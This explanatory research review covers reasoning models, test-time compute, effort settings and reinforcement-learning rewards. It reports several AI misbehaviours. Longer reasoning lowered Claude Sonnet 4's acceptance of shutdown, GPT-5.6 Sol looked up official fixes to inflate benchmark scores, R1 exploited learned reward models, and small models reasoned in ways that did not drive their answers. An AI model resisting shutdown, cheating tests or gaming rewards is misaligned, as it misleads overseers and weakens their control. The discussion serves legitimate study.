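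Once a chain has finished naturally, starting another seems to be a better use of tokens than forcing the first to continue. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave small models trained to imitate R1 a budget of 16,000 tokens per question. Splitting the budget across several separate chains gave about 22% higher accuracy than repeatedly adding "Wait" to one chain. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that parallel methods could improve s1-32B further. Search guided by a large model that scored individual steps did better than voting, although their token counts leave out the scoring model's computation. When they asked for very long chains instead, 12 of the 30 answers exceeded the model's context window.

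Models can answer easy questions almost as accurately with less reasoning. R1 used an average of 1,388 tokens on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and Marjanović and colleagues cut its output nearly in half with little loss of accuracy.

### Tasks where more thinking hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and the correct answer is always two.

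Each model was tested in two ways. In the "controlled" version, the model was asked to think more or less. In the "natural" version, five answers to each question were sampled and ranked by length. The comparison is useful because only the natural version has the problem of bad attempts running long.

Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no thinking, but only 85–90% with long thinking. Its accuracy declined in both the natural version and the controlled version, in which Gema and colleagues requested the length. This is good evidence that the extra thinking caused the decline. R1's accuracy on questions with five mathematical distractions fell from 70% to 30% in the natural version but did not decline in the controlled version, so most of that fall probably occurred because R1 thought longer when it was confused. On logic puzzles, every model's accuracy fell with length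 in the natural version, but the results were mixed in the controlled version.

The models' reasoning suggests why they get more distracted the longer they think. They tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and sometimes considered the simple answer before returning to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by distractions, but questions that resembled familiar puzzles misled it. Given a trivial question worded like the birthday paradox, it tended to apply the real paradox's solution. It did better when irrelevant text made the paradox harder to recognise.

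In another task, models predicted students' grades from details about their lives. With more thinking, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this.

Longer thinking also lowered the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off, from 60% with little reasoning to 47% with a lot. For o3, the share rose slightly.

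Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to produce failures, and found no such decline on GSM8K or other standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that more thinking can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

### How much of the training gain is extra length

R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, so reinforcement learning may have helped mostly by getting the model to think for longer. If so, a base model given the same number of tokens should do about as well.

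*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version of it on 120 AIME problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens for both. The base model solved 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%, but the trained model also used about twice as many tokens on average (6,504 versus 3,248).

Two base-model answers therefore use about as many tokens as one trained-model answer. In a larger run of the same experiment, the base model solved 20.8% of the problems at least once in four tries, while the trained model solved 19.8% with a single answer. So the base model needed about twice the tokens, plus someone to pick out the correct answer, to match the trained model. Using the extra tokens for repeated attempts does not explain the gain.

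Making the base model sound more thoughtful does not reproduce the full gain from training either. The trained model began nearly every answer with "Alright" and used "Wait" nearly six times per answer. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright", it solved 13.2% of the problems, so that one word produced about a third of the gain. But inserting "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. In a version that inserted the word more freely, all 282 answers with six or more forced "Waits" were wrong.

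They then let the base model write the answer but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the full gain, and the answers grew to 6,217 tokens. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, not to pauses or signs of checking. Apparently the trained model picks better tokens at a few points, and longer answers follow from them. The detailed tests used one small model, but the substitution worked about as well on an easier test with two others, one of them a Llama.

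*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to the base model. It compares 24 ways of sampling from Qwen2.5-7B with the trained version from *SimpleRL-Zoo* on MATH-500. When both models had the same number of samples per question, none of the 24 matched the trained model's coverage with up to four samples, but 2 did with eight and 13 did with sixteen. Sun and colleagues conclude that much of the gain is in sampling efficiency, meaning that training makes the model much more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find. However, they counted samples, not tokens.

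The opposite approach is to make a reasoning model write less. *L1* (2025) describes a small model trained to keep to a requested length. *L1* compares the model at short lengths with its non-reasoning base and GPT-4o, and concludes that models trained for long reasoning also perform well when they reason briefly. Checking and self-correction were about half as common in the model's 512-token answers as in its 4,096-token ones.

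Comparing a trained model's scores with reasoning on and off can overstate the value of long thinking, because training a model to use fewer tokens well can close much of the gap. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 77.1% with 8,728 tokens when thinking and 53.0% with 1,943 when not. A version tuned for direct answers scored 71.8% with 3,573 tokens.

### Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

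All of this assumes that a model uses the reasoning it writes, which an outcome reward doesn't require.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short at every point and forcing the model to answer. If p_k is the probability of its eventual answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens, then the causal importance of the reasoning is

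CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are, with each treated here as the chance of a yes-or-no event. If the answer's probability stays at 0.9 from before the reasoning starts, every term is zero. If it is 0.1 until just before the end and then jumps to 0.9, nearly every term is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms).

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding correct answers. Causal importance, which measures how much the reasoning affects the answer, fell on 19 of them. On 18 it ended below 0.1, so the model had in effect chosen its answer before reasoning. They also tested whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning equally well with or without the question. This measure fell on 17 kinds of puzzle.

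As a check, they also trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well as training it to reason. On the other puzzles, the model that reasoned was 18 percentage points more accurate.

The finding shows that a correct answer and a long chain of thought are not enough to infer that the chain produced the answer. It does not establish that R1-Zero's chains of thought on the AIME contributed nothing to its answers. The models were small, and many of the puzzles, such as rotating a grid of numbers, may be solvable without intermediate steps. Both measures rose reliably on puzzles where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, and R1-Zero's gain on the AIME was larger.

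The problem also seems fixable. On eight puzzles where the reasoning had become useless, fine-tuning on as few as 64 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised causal importance to about 0.4. Adding causal importance to the reward also worked, with similar accuracy and without example solutions.

### Effort settings in 2026

Most leading models now have an effort setting that lets users choose how much the model thinks. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested these settings in eight recent models on mathematics, science questions, software repair and command-line tasks.

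Models often solved more tasks at higher effort, but not always. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on the command-line tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Each task had only one run per setting, and repeated runs on another test produced reversals at about the rate expected from chance. The drop is therefore weak evidence that extra effort hurts, and no evidence that it helps.

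The evidence on cost is stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every reasoning-effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on software repair rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. Turning reasoning off was not always cheaper, because a model working in stages could compensate by taking more steps. GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model, made about four times as many calls with reasoning off as with a little reasoning, and cost 4.6 times as much.

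Some of the apparent benefit of effort on the software test came from cheating. The files included the project's history, where a model could find the official fix. Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Other tests from 2026 also found small returns at the top of the range:

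- On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether models can organise scattered information, high effort used 12% more tokens for GPT-5.6 Terra and changed its score by −1.0 points, which is within the margin of error. A vote over three runs added half a point at three times the cost.
- In *GTAGym* (2026), a set of video-game tasks, maximum effort was not consistently better than high effort for three Chinese models, although the comparison was not a controlled one.
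- *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found sharply diminishing returns beyond moderate effort in every model family it covered. Accuracy fell at maximum effort for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and for GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench.

These results cover only the last one or two increases in effort, between settings that already allow a lot of thinking, so the first few thousand tokens could still bring large gains. Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that starting at the lowest setting and moving up only when a check shows the answer is wrong did at least as well as always using the highest. This policy was also cheaper for most of the commercial models, but it needs a reliable check, which many real tasks lack.

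Differences between models are often larger than differences between settings. On the hardest group of thermodynamics problems in *ThermoQA* (2026), Claude Opus used about 20 times as many tokens as Gemini and scored about 6 points higher. On one group of tasks in *InfoOrgBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came within 3.2 points of GPT-6.1 Sol with about a fifth of the tokens. On another group, Sol used about four times as many tokens as Sonnet and scored 27.1 points higher. According to Brown (2026), as summarised in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), scores keep rising with test-time compute without a clear plateau. Brown wants developers to publish the whole curve of performance against compute instead of a single score.

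## What the results say about learning from experience

People often cite o1 and R1-Zero in support of a much broader claim, that AI systems will get further by learning from their own experience than by imitating people. The best-known case for it is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They quote DeepSeek's praise of reinforcement learning as a sign that language models may already have begun to learn from experience.

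They use "experience" to mean data that a system generates by acting and seeing what happens. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman, and that the useful human data in mathematics, programming and science is running out. A fixed procedure for making synthetic data would also stop helping once the system outgrew it. Experience keeps helping because a stronger system attempts harder things and learns from the results.

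R1-Zero supports this claim only if its improvement came from its own trials, if human examples did not limit that improvement, and if the approach extends to problems whose answers a program can't check. The evidence for the first condition is good, the evidence for the second is mixed, and there is not much evidence yet for the third.

### The model's own trials

During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero learned only from responses it had written itself, though people had supplied the questions, the reference answers and the pretraining text. Neither better prompts nor random rewards have come close to reproducing its gain.

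R1-Zero learned from a small amount of experience, though. Even if all 5.3 million of its responses had reached the length limit, they would have contained about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number used to pretrain V3-Base. Silver and Sutton expect the amount of experience to eventually far exceed the amount of human data.

They have a better example in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in a formal language that a program can check. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its reinforcement-learning algorithm then generated about 100 million more. (These figures count only formal proofs, so they aren't directly comparable with R1-Zero's.)

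R1-Zero also falls well short of the kind of learner that Silver and Sutton describe:

| What Silver and Sutton expect | What R1-Zero did |
|---|---|
| A long stream of experience, with goals far in the future | Answered separate questions, one response at a time |
| Actions in a digital or physical environment | Wrote text |
| Rewards from the consequences of actions | Earned rewards for passing software tests or matching a reference answer |
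| Ways of thinking that need not resemble human ones | Reasoned in ordinary text, sometimes in mixed languages |

The difference in rewards is probably the most important. Silver and Sutton warn that a system trained to match experts' answers can inherit the experts' mistakes. A system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. Contest mathematics mostly avoids this problem because the reference answers are nearly always right. In a science where the experts are wrong, a reward like R1-Zero's would train the model to agree with them.

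### Whether human examples set a ceiling

Models learn from human examples in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and R1-Zero is evidence only about fine-tuning. It scored 39 points higher on the AIME than V3, which DeepSeek had trained more conventionally from the same base. OpenAI also said that a model could do better by learning from its own chains of thought than from ones written by people. So imitating the available human solutions was limiting how well models performed.

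R1-Zero's lead over the average human competitor on AIME, 77.9% to 37.8%, doesn't show that it went beyond its human data. V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics written by people far better than the average contestant, and every AIME problem has a known solution. A model would have to solve a problem that nobody had solved to show that it had gone beyond human knowledge.

AI systems produced new mathematics in 2025 and 2026, which shows that they were not just repeating solutions they had read. But they may also have relied on pretraining, search, software tools or thousands of attempts. These results therefore support the argument for learning from experience only where the developers attribute them to reinforcement learning.

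Silver and Sutton credit reinforcement learning for AlphaProof, which won a medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and report that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But olympiad problems have known solutions, so solving them doesn't show that a system can surpass people. AlphaZero is still the clearest case of a system that did. It learned without human games and found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

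Sutton doubts that a language model is a good place to start. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess at how to approach problems, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience.

Sutton rejected this. In his view, prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true or what works, and predicting text provides no standard for judging either. He accepted that a model can have a goal in mathematics, such as finding a proof. But he thought mathematics involves working out the consequences of known rules, which is very different from learning how the physical world behaves.

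Sutton's objection about truth is weaker against R1-Zero than against a model that only predicts text. He allows that people can supply prior knowledge where there is a reward, because the system can then test it. R1-Zero's reward for correct answers provided such a test, so what V3-Base had learned from the web could serve as prior knowledge for mathematics by his definition.

Sutton's other reason is historical. He thinks researchers who begin with human knowledge tend to get locked into it and then lose to people whose methods scale better, which is the theme of his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". The worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about what researchers will do, so R1-Zero can't confirm or refute it.

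Sutton sounded more conciliatory in 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they used enormous amounts of computation and then ran into the limits of a finite internet. He added that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle. Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with him, had no objection to any amount of pretraining.

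Their main complaint was that a language model stops learning once people start using it, since its parameters no longer change. The complaint also applies to R1-Zero, whose training ended after 198 hours.

### One reward for a long chain

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, agrees that models can learn from their own trials but thinks they do it very inefficiently. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), that it is like "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may attempt a problem hundreds of times, and the only feedback is which attempts reached the right answer. Like Kambhampati, he objects that training then also rewards the wrong turns in the successful attempts. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

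A verdict of right or wrong gives a model little information. It carries at most one bit, and a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits. The correctness verdicts on all of R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses would fit in about two-thirds of a megabyte.

That seems far too little to teach a model mathematics from nothing, though it could be enough to reinforce the existing habits that work. This argument calls for caution, because a system that can make millions of attempts can learn a lot even if each one provides little information. By Sutton's account, AlphaGo also got its feedback only from the final outcomes of its games, and it went on to beat the world's best players.

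The standard remedy for sparse rewards is a value function, which in PPO is the value model. Sutton explained to Patel that in chess, capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the move. DeepSeek left out the value model, so R1-Zero, the usual example of successful reinforcement learning on language models, was trained without a tool that Sutton considers basic.

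Karpathy's objection is about efficiency. He still thinks reinforcement learning is better than imitation and can find solutions no person would have thought of. His objection matters more as tasks get longer, because each verdict takes more work to get and covers more decisions.

### Tasks that are slow to check

DeepSeek ran into this problem in software engineering. R1 beat V3 by about 30 points on contest programming but by less than 4 on Aider-Polyglot, which is closer to ordinary software work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek did relatively little reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks because they take a long time to evaluate, which slows down training.

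The small gain is therefore weak evidence that the method fails in software engineering. Tests can check the code, but running them takes time. The same applies to any long task in which a model uses tools. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had taken an hour, DeepSeek would have had to run about 27,000 of them at once to finish in the same 198 hours. DeepSeek planned to run evaluations alongside training instead of waiting for them.

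Software engineering now looks like one of the method's successes. A passage that Willison (2026) posted in April describes OpenAI's Codex working for an hour to restructure a whole code base. According to the passage, progress has been rapid partly because programs can verify the rewards, for example by running unit tests, whereas writing is much harder to judge. Another reason it gives is that businesses pay well for such work, so AI developers concentrate on it. Some of the progress may therefore reflect developers' effort rather than the ease of checking.

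An older example of a long task with tools is a system Karpathy worked on at OpenAI, years before language models were any good. It was meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it hardly ever earned a reward, so it couldn't learn. Developers now train similar systems successfully, he told Patel, but they start from a language model. This is the zero-reward problem in another setting, and here pretraining on human text made learning from experience possible.

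### Transfer from mathematics

Reinforcement learning on problems that can be checked automatically could also help a model with tasks that can't, if the gains transfer. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by comparing ways of training models on mathematics. According to Cheng and colleagues, the gains from reinforcement learning transferred more widely than those from supervised fine-tuning, and the training did less damage to other abilities.

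Cheng and colleagues' own results are more complicated. They took the Qwen and Gemma models from their coverage experiments and also tested them on programming, knowledge, planning and general abilities. Both models had got better at mathematics after training on the same problems, but on many of the other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve its results on every test.

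Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not, so Gemma had more general ability to lose, and some of Qwen's gains may come from simply learning to answer questions. Even so, the experiment shows that success in mathematics does not reliably predict how performance changes in other areas.

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. This made Gemma worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on many but improved on some, and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond it scored higher than the versions trained by reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen's performance declined less because the solutions came from a model in the same family.

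Their theory of strategy selection offers an explanation. Suppose that three strategies all solve the training problems, but the teacher's solutions use only one of them. Reinforcement learning rewards all three, so the model keeps using them in roughly the same proportions as before. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions teaches only the one they use. If a new task needs one of the other two, the fine-tuned model will probably do badly. The model trained by reinforcement learning will probably do badly only if the new task needs a strategy that didn't work on the training problems.

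*Retaining by Doing* (2026), which Cheng and colleagues cite, attributes much of the resistance to forgetting to the model's training on its own outputs. This counts in favour of learning from one's own trials, whether or not the model discovers anything new. But the evidence that models gain new abilities outside mathematics is much patchier than the evidence that they keep old ones.

### Rewards without an automatic check

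The alternative is to find a reward for the other tasks themselves. DeepSeek tried this in R1's last stage of training. It trained one reward model to judge helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of responses that V3 had compared. It trained another to judge safety, using 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe.

The last stage of R1's training had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the learned rewards for general tasks only in the final 400. It had found that the model began to exploit these rewards when trained on them for more steps. In its test of the helpfulness reward, for example, programming scores fell. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with rewards that came from fixed rules.

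Even the short run had a large effect on R1's scores. During the last stage, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its score on a similar test, ArenaHard, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. Both tests use a language model as the judge, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect the comparisons for its reward model. R1 may therefore have partly learned to write what language models rate highly, so these scores don't measure how much more helpful it became to people.

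Karpathy described a more extreme failure to Patel. In one training run on math problems, with a language model as the judge, the reward jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had never seen such text and happened to rate it as certainly correct. Developers can teach the judge that this string is wrong, but a model with billions of parameters has endless other weaknesses. Karpathy guessed that training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. DeepSeek's 400 steps suggest he was too pessimistic, but only by a modest factor.

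A possible compromise is to let a learned judge rank responses only after an automatic check has separated right from wrong. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, sort the responses to each question by correctness first and by a learned step-scorer's rating second. The response in place ρ out of G then gets the advantage

A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1)

With six responses, the advantages from first to last place are 2, 1.2, 0.4, −0.4, −1.2 and −2. If three responses are correct, the highest-rated wrong one ranks fourth and gets −0.4. Ranking by the scorer alone could have given it 2.

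Pronesti and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-parameter models. One task was to assess how far flaws in a clinical trial might have biased its results, and another was to answer medical questions:

| Training | Risk of bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 60.0% |
| Correctness only | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| Step-scorer only | 54.7% | No usable result |
| Correctness first, then step-scorer | 59.5% | 65.2% |

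The combined method did best on both, by about 2 points, and the scorer alone was the least reliable. The combined method's ordering also reportedly limits the harm when a model exploits the scorer in longer training, but it can't remove the danger. When all the responses to a question are wrong, the scorer alone decides the ranking. The model can then learn from questions that would teach it nothing under GRPO, but it can also earn a high score with a wrong answer.

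The bias task also shows that a reward can be easy to check without being grounded in experience. A program can check whether the model's answer of "low", "high" or "unclear" matches the reference answer, but the reference answer is the opinion of the people who reviewed the trial. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward human prejudgement and think it limits a system to ideas that human raters already appreciate.

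Written grading criteria have much the same limitation. A developer can break a vague question, such as whether medical advice is good, into specific ones, such as whether the answer mentions a dangerous side effect. Specific questions should be easier to judge consistently, and *G3PO* reports some success on open-ended medical questions graded this way. But someone has to write the criteria before knowing what the advice will lead to. If a language model applies them, the model being trained can also learn to give answers that score well without being good.

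Silver and Sutton would rather reward an agent for the consequences of its actions. A fitness assistant could earn rewards for changes in the user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor for the user's exam results. People could still give feedback, such as reporting whether a cake tasted good rather than judging the recipe in advance. A separate neural network could combine these measurements according to what the user wants and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied.

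This is only a proposal. Heart rates and exam scores respond slowly and depend on many things besides the assistant, so they would be a far noisier signal than a check of a mathematics answer. A system could also raise a measurement without helping the user, and Silver and Sutton rely on the user's feedback to catch this. The closest example in the interviews to a working system is Cursor's autocomplete model, which the company updates with its users' data. Javed accepts this as a form of continual learning but finds it inefficient because it pools everyone's data instead of adapting to each person.

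### A gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

If good rewards are much easier to find for checkable tasks, models should improve faster on those tasks than on others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, although they expect capabilities in general to keep improving quickly. As evidence, they cite a test in which expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

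The rejections are good evidence that a gap exists, but they don't show that it is growing. Showing that would take measurements of both kinds of task at different times. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models. Research papers are long and messy as well as hard to check, so the agents may have failed because the work was long, rather than because of how developers reward models.

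The line between the two kinds of task also changes over time. In January 2025, DeepSeek listed software engineering among R1's weaknesses, but by 2026 software engineering was a leading example of what reinforcement learning can do. An advocate of learning from experience could reply to Kapoor and colleagues that reinforcement learning will also succeed at other open-ended work once somebody builds a suitable environment and reward. That is plausible for work with measurable results, but it is harder to see how it would apply to judging whether a research question is worth asking, because the consequences may take years to appear.

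### Selection among candidate solutions

Many researchers take a middle view, that pretraining supplies the candidate solutions and rewards select among them. DeepSeek explains R1-Zero's success this way. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution" that gets a model to the point where reinforcement learning can begin. Cheng and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of the same idea.

This view fits most of the evidence. It explains why the base model matters so much, why a model can't learn from problems it never solves, and why a few bits of feedback per problem can greatly change a model's scores. It also explains why both sides can cite R1-Zero as support, since human text made the result possible and the model's own trials produced a gain that imitating human solutions had not.

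Reinforcement learning may be able to take a model much beyond its base, which is the question behind the dispute over repeated sampling, because the candidate responses change as the model does. R1-Zero generated about 650 batches of responses during training, and only the first came from V3-Base. Every later batch came from a model that training had already altered, and that model could produce solutions V3-Base would almost never have written.

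AlphaZero also learned by selecting among its own candidates, starting from random moves. It reached superhuman chess because the rules gave every game a definite result and it could play as many games as it needed. Pretraining makes a language model's first candidates far better than random. How much selection can then improve the model depends on whether developers can keep finding problems it sometimes solves and rewards it can't cheat.
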